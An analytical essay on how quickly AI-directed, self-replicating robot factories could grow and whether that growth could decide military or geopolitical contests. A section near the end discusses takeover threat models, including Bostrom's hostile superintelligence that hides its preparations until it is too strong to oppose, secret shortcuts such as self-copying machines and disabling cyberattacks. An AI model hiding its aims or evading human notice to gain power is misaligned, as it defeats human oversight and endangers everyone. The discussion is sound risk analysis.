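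AI management would probably raise these figures, but starting production sooner wouldn't by itself raise them dramatically. Denain and Rivière expect about 200,000 humanoids a year by the end of 2027. Reaching 5 to 10 million a year three years later means doubling output roughly every seven months. If AI brought the new factories into production four months sooner, output at the end of 2030 would be about 50% higher, provided the reducer makers sped up too. A larger gain would require AI to shorten the doubling time, for example by helping suppliers expand or by designing robots with fewer scarce parts.

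### Unwritten knowledge and slow adoption

Sceptics doubt that AI could quickly take over even the thinking, because much of what factory workers know has never been written down. Karvonen, who has worked as a machinist, gives the example of turning a long, thin brass rod. Textbooks recommend several light cuts, but the rod bends and vibrates. A machinist may instead start with a bar four times as thick and cut to the final diameter in one deep pass, so that the uncut metal supports the section being cut. Machinists teach each other such tricks in person. An AI system learning by trial and error would break expensive equipment, and some defects appear only years later.

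Karvonen also sees ways around the problem. Software already simulates most machining well, though many other processes have no good simulation, and automated AI researchers might find methods that learn from fewer examples. Andy suggests that machine shops have many old files pairing drawings with the programs used to cut the parts, and that these would be valuable training data. According to an opinion article in Fortune (2026), recording workers' knowledge in software matters more to a factory than buying machines.

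Willow Run partly supports both sides. Ford got much of the San Diego foremen's unwritten knowledge onto paper, but this took many months, and the new drawings still didn't suit the Dallas plant. AI could probably do such work much faster by filming the job and questioning the workers, though workers who expected the AI to replace them would have a reason not to help.

Firms are also slow to benefit from new tools. In a survey of about 6,000 executives in four countries, published in February 2026, more than 80% reported no change in productivity over the previous three years, although most of their firms had adopted AI. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas expects some of the obstacles to ease soon, as companies train their staff and settle on standard tools. Most of the surveyed firms were also under little pressure to change and used weaker systems than are now available.

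A government in a hurry could make adoption much faster by choosing a few plants, paying for the sensors and software, and requiring managers to follow the AI's plans. Ilzetzki found that stretched wartime plants were more likely to adopt new methods, which suggests that pressure helps. But the plants he studied took about a year to show their full gains, and it would take time to establish that a new system's instructions were safe to follow.

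## Factories run by robots that build more robots

An AI system that directs human workers can raise output only until it runs short of workers. If robots could do all the physical work, factories could also build their own workforce. Davidson and Hadshar, in the rough research note that suggested a tenfold gain from AI direction, think this could start an industrial explosion, a period of accelerating growth in which automated factories build more automated factories.

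At present a country gains little from a factory it can't staff. American toolmakers in 1941 could use machine tools to build more machine tools, but they still had to find machinists to run them. According to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out buildings and machines. If factories could also build the robots that staff them, their owners could put most of the output into more factories and robots, which would in turn build more. A stock of machines that doubles every year grows 1,024-fold in ten years.

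### What has to copy itself

A robot could assemble another robot from finished parts, but making those parts takes a large part of modern industry. The gears need hardened steel and grinding machines, the motors need copper and magnets, and the control computers need chip factories. Those industries also need mines, power stations and other machines. Davidson and Hadshar therefore expect many kinds of machine, spread over a set of factories, to reproduce as a group. Many of the first machines might be humanoid, because most existing equipment was designed for human workers.

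The group wouldn't have to replace the whole economy. Binder points out that it could grow without automated doctors, lawyers or babysitters. But it would need every part of its own machines. If it made 95% of each robot and bought the precision gears from outside, it could grow only as fast as the gear makers did. Denain and Rivière found that gears would be the first limit on robot production in human-run factories too.

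### Two rough estimates of the doubling time

Davidson and Hadshar's first estimate compares the value of a factory's buildings and machines with the value it adds in a year. A billion-dollar factory that adds a billion dollars a year, in the form of new equipment, could pay for a copy of itself in one year. For American manufacturing in 2022, figures from the government's Bureau of Economic Analysis give

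$5.4 trillion of capital ÷ $2.6 trillion of output a year ≈ 2.1 years

(The note gives both amounts in billions, which is far too small for the whole sector. Its summary table also inverts this ratio and the next one.) They think AI control might shorten the time by a factor of two to four, to between six months and a year.

That factor is a guess. The calculation also leaves out the capital in the mines, power stations and railways that manufacturers depend on. But new machines could start producing before the 2.1 years were up. If they did so immediately and never wore out, the stock would double in about 1.4 years even without better management.

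The second estimate compares the cost of a humanoid robot with the value of its work. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night under expert AI direction might do six times as much, worth $240,000. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in

$100,000 ÷ $240,000 a year ≈ 5 months

But today's price covers only a small share of the factory's cost, because the owner can spread that cost over many years. Suppose $20,000 of the $100,000 pays for a factory over ten years. A robot population that doubled every year would have to build that much factory space in one year, so the $20,000 would become $200,000. Each robot would then cost $280,000 and take 14 months to pay for itself. Davidson and Hadshar also add the extra cost of building quickly and subtract the savings from free AI engineers. They again estimate about a year or less, though they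 give this method less weight.

The agreement between the two results is weak evidence, because both rest on current prices and on similar guesses about how much AI would help. The note's main text gives a doubling time on the order of a year, but its appendix ends with "a few years". The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

### Von Neumann's growth rate

Binder based his estimate on input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The most recent detailed American tables cover 402 industries in 2017, and his calculation uses the 398 whose products the tables also track separately. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns. From both sets of tables he computed the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes, a quantity that the mathematician John von Neumann had defined.

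Suppose a machine can either make 10 tonnes of steel a year or use 5 tonnes a year to build one new machine. Of 300 machines, 100 can make 1,000 tonnes of steel, exactly enough for the other 200 to build 200 machines. The stock then grows at 200 ÷ 300, or 67% a year. Any other split is slower. With 150 machines on each task, the builders make only 150 machines and half the steel goes unused. With 60 making steel, the other 240 have enough steel to build only 120 machines.

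At 67% a year, the stock doubles in about 12.5 months if each machine starts work as soon as it is finished, or about 16 months if each needs six months to enter service.

For hundreds of industries the condition is

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x is the list of every industry's yearly output. Ax is what the industries use up in production, and Dx replaces what wears out. B gives the capital each industry needs per unit of output, so gBx is the new capital required for growth at rate g. Von Neumann's growth rate is the g at which all the industries balance at once.

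The table below converts the growth rates in Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) into doubling times in months. Each row includes one more cost than the row above.

| Included in the calculation | Plants keep today's hours | Plants run day and night, with normal stoppages | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free robots and computing | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots at $30,000 each, and computing | 15 | 11 | 7 |
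| Costlier mining and energy | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Construction and installation delays | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Some output goes to consumers | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns. The delays in the table average six months for buildings and one month for equipment. The last row depends on how much people choose to consume, which can't be predicted from the tables. Most other rich countries' tables give doubling times of 1 to 1.8 years with free robots and today's hours.

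These figures all assume that industry keeps its 2017 methods. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that methods better suited to robots would shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months. Robot factories could do without offices, use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and return to some older methods. He calculates that the maximum growth rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947 because industry has replaced workers with expensive machinery. A 1947 steel mill needed more workers but less capital per tonne, which would be an advantage if robots were cheap. The four-to-eight-month estimate is less certain than the one-year figure. For instance, its limits on cheaper equipment are estimates by the AI model Claude that aren't based on measurements.

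### Why the first doubling takes longer

An economy can grow at von Neumann's rate only if it already has the right mix of industries, and no present economy does. Machinery makes up 1.1% of American output but would make up about 17% in the fastest-growing mix. Primary metals would have to rise from 0.6% to 6.7%.

In the steel-and-machines example, suppose 30 of the 300 machines work in those two industries and the other 270 keep making consumer goods. The total doubles to 600 when the 30 have grown to 330, which takes about 3.6 years. The next doubling, to 1,200, takes about a year and a half.

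Binder modelled the same transition for the American economy in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, using energy production as a rough measure of the economy's size. If plants ran day and night, half of output went into investment and new capital took six months to enter service, energy production would double in 4.3 years and again in another 2.3. With only 30% invested and a one-year delay, the first doubling would take almost seven years.

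Davidson and Hadshar expect existing factories to speed up the early stages by switching to robot production. Binder finds that reusing existing capital would bring the first doubling of energy production forward by a few months at most. Most of that capital is already used to make things people need, and much of the rest is housing. But Davidson and Hadshar may be right about robots. Machinery output could double within months because it starts so small, and in Binder's model the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year. Production of a single product given priority for the new machinery could increase before the whole economy doubles.

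### How learning could speed up the doublings

Going from one million robots to one billion takes ten doublings, or ten years if each takes a year. Robots would probably become cheaper to make as output grew, as Wright's law implies. If the cost halves, the same factories can build twice as many, so the doubling time also halves. Based on data for other products, Davidson and Hadshar think the doubling time would halve after every one to five doublings. They found no trustworthy data for robots.

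| Doublings before the doubling time halves | Years from one million to one billion robots | Length of the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Never halves | 10 | 1 year |
| 5 | 7.5 | 6 months |
| 3 | 5.4 | 6 to 7 weeks |
| 1 | 2 | 17 hours |

Their estimate for the economy as a whole, that the doubling time halves every three doublings, corresponds to a progress ratio of 79%, almost the same as the standard assumption for aircraft. But Lafond and colleagues found that only about half of the wartime fall in costs came from experience, and the rest from the passage of time. If that held for robots and growth was too fast for time to contribute much, the doubling time would halve only every six doublings, and reaching a billion robots would take about eight years.

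The bottom row is implausible because new machines take time to enter service. If each new machine took three months to start work, a system that could otherwise double every six weeks would take three months to double. As the doubling time approaches the delay, cheaper robots speed up growth less and less.

A reader of Davidson and Hadshar's note objected that a superintelligence should learn more from each robot and so need fewer doublings. Davidson replied that it might learn ten times as much per robot, but only as a one-time gain. The doubling time might fall to a month at 10 billion robots instead of 100 billion, and costs would then fall as before. On the three-doublings assumption, a tenfold gain from the start would cut every doubling time by a little more than half, so reaching a billion robots would take about two and a half years. Davidson accepted that the advantage could become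 much larger if human engineers reached a limit that a superintelligence did not.

### Chips and the jobs robots can't do

Some readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought advanced computer chips would hold everything else back. Chip factories are extremely complex, and it might be hard to build many more of the machines that print the smallest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital a robot economy needs, and that such an economy could make up for long lead times by building more capacity. He added that he hadn't studied the question in detail. Another reader suggested that older kinds of chip would be much easier to produce in quantity.

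An input that makes up a small share of total cost can still be hard to expand, as wartime factories found with thread grinders. The amount of computing needed is also uncertain. Binder uses a middle estimate of what it takes to match a human brain, but the highest plausible estimate is ten thousand times the lowest. He writes that robots and chips could cost ten times as much without significantly affecting growth. In his own series, however, that increase slows growth considerably, raising the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years at today's plant hours, though growth at that rate would still be extraordinary.

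Other critics expect that a few jobs will still need people. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold, or more than four doublings, before it ran short of people. His argument works if most people can learn the remaining task. If it takes years of training, as toolmaking did in 1941, the shortage would begin much sooner.

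### Energy and permits

A solar panel has to generate as much energy as it took to make before it can power the production of another. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder puts this payback time at about 1.6 years for current solar power, including energy used in the supply chain. Even if nothing else limited growth, solar power would take at least about 13 months to double. A whole economy running on solar power would take about 17 months to double. Fossil fuels would allow a doubling time of about seven months, but they would release vast amounts of carbon dioxide, and a fourfold expansion would use up most of the world's oil.

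Solar panels could be much quicker to copy if they didn't have to last 25 years. Binder's design uses a thin plastic sheet that lasts one year, with iron-air batteries for the night. He calculates that a grid carrying this power 1,000 kilometres, together with the factories that make it, could double in about 16 days. The design depends on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale, and on a battery catalyst that has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. The estimate is therefore better evidence of what physics permits than of what a first robot economy could build.

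Permits could cause longer delays than construction does. Binder's estimate of four to eight months assumes that regulation takes no time. In his earlier calculation, a doubling time of about 11 months would rise to 17 if new buildings took an average of two years to become useful. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, a summary of an interview with him, puts the doubling time at roughly a year even under heavy regulation, which seems optimistic.

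Governments could also refuse permission altogether, or approve only a fixed number of power stations each year, and growth would then no longer compound. Binder thinks factories would move to places that allowed them, and that the wealth those places gained would put pressure on the rest. This is plausible over decades, but a ban in a few countries with essential suppliers might delay everyone else for years.

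### The missing first generation of robots

All of these calculations start from robots that can already do the work. Davidson and Hadshar wrote in May 2025 that the world had made fewer than 100,000 humanoids and that none could run a factory. They expect production to take years to reach the millions even after someone develops a perfect humanoid, which adds a delay before the first doubling.

Binder argues that robots mainly lack intelligence. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, so machines can do skilled work when something competent controls them. He thinks an AI system able to do every job that people do remotely could also control a robot, because some of those jobs need spatial reasoning and real-time control. But the arms were worth using only where a person couldn't go, which suggests they were slow or expensive. They are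 weak evidence that robots could do a whole factory's work cheaply.

Mediocre robots would slow growth but might not stop it. A robot that costs three times as much as Binder assumes and works at a third of the speed costs nine times as much per job. In his case where robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the doubling time is still about a year and a half if plants run day and night. It would be a bigger problem if robots couldn't do some essential job at any price, because people would then have to do it. A forum user who reposted an article by Moorhouse (2026) commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals "very little about its likelihood".

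### Fruit flies and the top speed

Davidson and Hadshar looked to biology for the fastest speed an industrial explosion might eventually reach. Fruit flies have brains and can double their numbers in days, and rats can do so in about six weeks, so they suggest days or weeks as the shortest doubling time for robots. They also checked whether the Earth would run out of room before growth became that fast. If robots used 5% of the sunlight that reaches the planet and each needed as much power as a human body, the Earth could support 100 trillion of them.

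One reader objected that treating a fly's reproduction rate as the limit for robot factories was like treating a cheetah's speed as the limit for a robot's. Evolution didn't necessarily find the fastest possible way to reproduce, so a superintelligence might do better. The comparison could also overestimate how fast factories can multiply, because a fly eats food that other organisms have already made, while a factory has to start from ore. Binder notes that the fastest algae double every couple of hours using sunlight, but they can't generate electricity or hold a large, stable shape.

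Binder's solar calculation is a better guide because it starts from the energy needed to make metals and plastics. Across four designs, the shortest doubling time for the power supply ranged from ten days to a month, even with a twelve-day delay at each link in the supply chain. This supports Davidson and Hadshar's figure of weeks for energy. Binder thinks chips and robots might take longer to copy because their supply chains are more complicated, but he has no comparable calculation for them.

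## Whether an AI-led effort would need mass production to prevail

The growth rate of robot factories decides a contest only if the winner needs many factories. Writers on advanced AI disagree about whether it would, partly because they define victory differently. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an advantage decisive if its holder could use it to dominate the world. The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, asks the narrower question of whether AI could help a country take large amounts of territory from a nuclear-armed state.

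### Routes with little or no ramp-up

Bostrom expects a hostile superintelligence to avoid a long build-up that people could notice and stop. He describes one that hides its preparations and aims until it is too strong to oppose. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that nobody can name a superintelligence's methods in advance, just as a novice can safely predict that a chess program will win but not which moves it will make.

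Software is the most obvious shortcut, because it needs no factory. Davidson and Hadshar expect that the owner of a newly trained AI system could run millions of copies at once. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Mitre (2025) of the research organisation RAND said that AI might make possible a "wonder weapon", a cyberattack that could disable an enemy's ability to retaliate with one of its own. If so, the decisive quantity would be a single program.

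Fearon replies that the effect of disabling a nuclear rival's command systems would wear off. The attacker would have to follow up with physical force, or overthrow the government, before the victim repaired its systems. Production therefore matters again unless the attacker's existing forces are strong enough. He accepts that a country able to disable an enemy's systems while securing its own could gain a large conventional advantage, at least for a while.

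An AI system could also use goods that factories have already made, as Ukrainian volunteers did with hobby drones, or pay and persuade people to act for it. But rivals can buy the same goods, so it would have to use them better to gain an advantage. Fearon thinks early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, where its opponent had no nuclear weapons.

The most ambitious shortcut is a machine that copies itself. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined molecular machines that build things atom by atom, and gave the example of one that makes a copy of itself in 1,000 seconds. Ten hours is enough for 36 doublings, and

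2^36 ≈ 69 billion machines

With enough energy and raw material, the ramp-up would take less than a day. The chemist Richard Smalley objected that no device could handle individual atoms with the control this requires.

Davidson and Hadshar place nanotechnology last in their sequence, after robot factories, but allow that AI might develop it sooner. They also expect some kinds of research to wait for more physical infrastructure, because experiments need equipment. A self-copying machine would therefore cut the time from first prototype to decisive quantity to almost nothing, but it would not shorten the time needed to invent the first one, and nobody knows how to estimate how long that would take.

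Whether an AI-led effort would need mass production to prevail depends largely on how many physical experiments an AI system needs before a new design works. If AI-designed materials and machines regularly worked on the first or second attempt, a quick and secret route to prevailing would be much more plausible. According to the survey Wang cites, even chips seldom work on the first attempt, although engineers simulate them extensively before making them.

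The chess comparison is a good reason not to feel safe just because nobody can think of a shortcut. But it is poor evidence that a shortcut exists, since even the best chess program loses from a bad enough starting position. Fearon adds that if we assume AI could have any ability the laws of physics allow, the possible threats are endless and no policy could guard against them.

### What a head start is worth

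Binder thinks an automated economy could outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon. It would need no workers to build them and fewer and fewer soldiers to use them, so a small country could have more firepower than a much more populous one. On this view, the leader would prevail by outproducing its rivals, and how soon it did so would depend on how quickly it could ramp up production.

If two countries start with the same output and double it equally fast, but one starts earlier, its advantage is

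leader's output ÷ follower's output = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

| Lead | Doubling every 6 months | Every year | Every 2 years | Every 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1 year | 4 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 2 years | 16 | 4 | 2 | 1.4 |

Binder gives the example of a two-year lead at a one-year doubling time, which produces a fourfold advantage in output. In his model, though, the first doubling of electricity generation takes about four years. A two-year lead at that stage would give only about a 1.4-fold advantage in generation, although the leader could be much further ahead in robots, which start from almost nothing.

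If the countries start with different capacities, the result must be multiplied by the ratio of the leader's capacity to its rival's. With a one-year doubling time, a leader with a six-month lead but half its rival's capacity to build machines would have 0.5 × 1.4, or about 0.7, times the rival's output. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to human-level AI and still win the industrial one.

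When growth accelerates, the same lead in time becomes more valuable. If the follower repeats the leader's path two years later, the leader's advantage equals its own growth over the previous two years. Suppose output first doubles every year, and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The leader then produces 4 times as much as the follower after three years, 11 times as much after four and a half, and 45 times as much after five and a quarter. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that the leading country could eventually produce more than 99% of the world's output this way, but only if it tried hard to.

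Followers can also catch up by copying. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for RAND, models a leader and a follower that differ in technology, in how widely they use it and in hardware. The lead fades if technology spreads faster than the leader can turn its gains into further gains. The two sides converged in about a fifth of 4,000 simulations, while in about half the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

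These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they aren't probabilities. He sampled the parameter for whether a technological lead reinforces itself uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so the lead reinforced itself by assumption in about five-eighths of the runs. Those runs accounted for 96% of the hundredfold gaps. The parameter's real value matters far more than the average result, and nobody has measured it. Records of whether the gap between leading and following AI developers widens or narrows as AI takes over more of their research would help to estimate it.

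### When fourfold output would be decisive

Under Lanchester's square law, a force with four times as many units as its enemy wins unless each enemy unit is more than sixteen times as effective. In a long conventional war, in which both sides could bring most of their weapons into battle, a side that produced four times as many weapons would usually overwhelm the other.

Faster production would matter less in a short war, because both sides would start with existing stocks. Suppose each has 10,000 equally good weapons, and the leader adds 400 a month while the rival adds 100. After a year the leader has 14,800 and the rival 11,200, a ratio of only 1.3 to 1. After five years the ratio is only 2.1 to 1. Defenders may also need fewer weapons than attackers. Fearon guesses that AI would favour the defence on land, because better targeting does most harm to troops crossing open ground.

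Fearon doubts that output could be decisive at all, mainly because of nuclear weapons. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* claims that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. Fearon answers that a country able to destroy some of an invader's cities is dangerous to invade, however many drones the invader has. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it fairly secure against invasion. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, so a side that cares more about the outcome can win even if it produces less.

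To escape this, the leader would need a near-perfect defence or a way to disarm its rival in one attack. Fearon thinks either would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test together in advance. If all 1,000 independent steps in a plan must succeed and each works 99.9% of the time, the plan works only 37% of the time. For the plan to work 99% of the time, each step could fail no more than about once in 100,000 attempts. Spare equipment would improve the odds, and the rival's decoys would worsen them.

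Davidson and MacAskill suggest that having twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year technological advantage, enough for military dominance. The figure presumably comes from ordinary growth, since an economy that grows by 2.3% a year doubles in about 30 years. But Binder's robot economy doubles by copying factories that use 2017 methods, and copying alone would add no new technology. A leader that spent its extra output on research might gain such an advantage, so the makeup of the output matters as much as its size.

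Fearon's argument is strong against invasion but weaker against other ways of prevailing. A leader that outgrew everyone else might never need to invade. Fearon also concedes that his argument would fail if an AI could control people's minds. Nobody can safely test whether nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence, so this part of the dispute may stay unresolved.

### Slow institutions

Other sceptics point to the time between an invention and its widespread use. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates the invention of a method from the making of products, their early adoption, and later changes in how people work. The newsletter of the same name, which he writes with Sayash Kapoor, describes a "long causal chain" between better AI and its effects on society. Fearon similarly argues that even if an AI produced a brilliant idea for a drone swarm, people, often with conflicting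 interests, would still have to make thousands of small decisions about factories and military organisation.

Mitre told the senators that, historically, being able to adopt a technology has mattered more than being first to the breakthrough. This can favour a follower with better-organised armed forces, or the leader if it reorganises fastest. Fearon thinks the most important military effects may depend on which side uses AI to make its defence industry far more productive, so he would watch for much the same thing as Binder.

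Slow adoption is less of an obstacle to an attack by software. Kapoor and Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, accept that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They argue instead that defenders have similar tools and better access to their own systems. Binder doubts that slow adoption would hold back a robot economy for long, because AI workers would join firms much as skilled employees do. The most useful evidence would be how many months a government or company under real pressure takes to put a new AI capability into routine use in a factory or a military unit.

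### What rivals could do during the ramp-up

A leader that builds robot factories gives its rivals time to respond. Mines, power stations and factories are hard to hide, and the early ones would probably need imported gears or chips. Rivals might still misread what they saw. Miles Brundage, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, doubts that outside signs alone could show whether a country was using its computers for civilian or military purposes. A factory that can make many products would probably be just as hard to judge from outside.

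The easiest response for rivals would be to copy the leader. Kapoor and Narayanan think rival states can match the most advanced AI within months. With a one-year doubling time, cutting a two-year lead to six months would reduce the leader's advantage from 4-fold to 1.4-fold. One reader of the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects leaks and spying to fall sharply once AI systems replace the staff who know the secrets. That is plausible for software, but a robot economy could also leak secrets through its suppliers, customers and visible products. Even with heavy secrecy, the American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted only about four years.

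Rivals could also withhold parts. Sytsma simulated a follower that tried to restrict the leader's access to advanced computing and slow its build-up of hardware, starting when the leader's income was five times the follower's. Where the leader's technology reinforced itself, even the strongest restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in only 12% of cases and otherwise delayed it by about a year. Restrictions worked better when they began earlier or when the lead rested on accumulated hardware. An embargo would therefore be most useful before the leader can make its own gears and chips, though its lead may still look too small then to justify one.

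The same reasoning could tempt a rival to sabotage or attack the factories. Brundage warns that a state might feel it had to strike first if it believed its deterrent was about to fail. Even a mistaken belief could start a war. According to the editors' introduction to the volume, Karl Mueller, also of RAND, sets out ways to prevent such attacks: making them unlikely to succeed, threatening to retaliate, and reassuring rivals through openness or shared technology. The threat of retaliation deters sabotage less well than open attack, because the victim may not know who did it.

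Bargaining would suit both sides better than war. The leader could offer a share of its new wealth in return for parts and safety from attack. But its position would improve every month, so rivals would have reason to doubt that it would keep its promises once it no longer needed their cooperation. They could trust an agreement more easily if the leader went on depending on foreign parts, or if inspectors could check what its factories made.

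Secrecy avoids some of these dangers but slows the work, because a hidden programme can't openly buy machines or hire suppliers. Secrecy suits software and small quantities much better than an industrial build-up. This is one reason for a leader to prefer the shortcuts that Bostrom and others describe, if they exist.

Rivals would have AI as well. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States prepare to withstand a rival's AI-enabled forces by making its own systems more resilient and developing countermeasures. A follower with somewhat weaker AI might manage this, since it would only have to block an attack, not match the leader's output. If defence took a quarter as many weapons as attack, the follower could hold off a leader with four times as many weapons. It would need much more than a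 quarter of the leader's weapons if the leader's AI could find new methods faster than its own AI could counter them.

The LessWrong reader thinks even a small nation could outgrow the world with a long enough head start, provided nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. Forethought likewise leaves military intervention out of its economic analysis. A small nation would have the most trouble avoiding an attack or a trade cutoff, because it would need the most imports and have the fewest existing forces to protect its factories.
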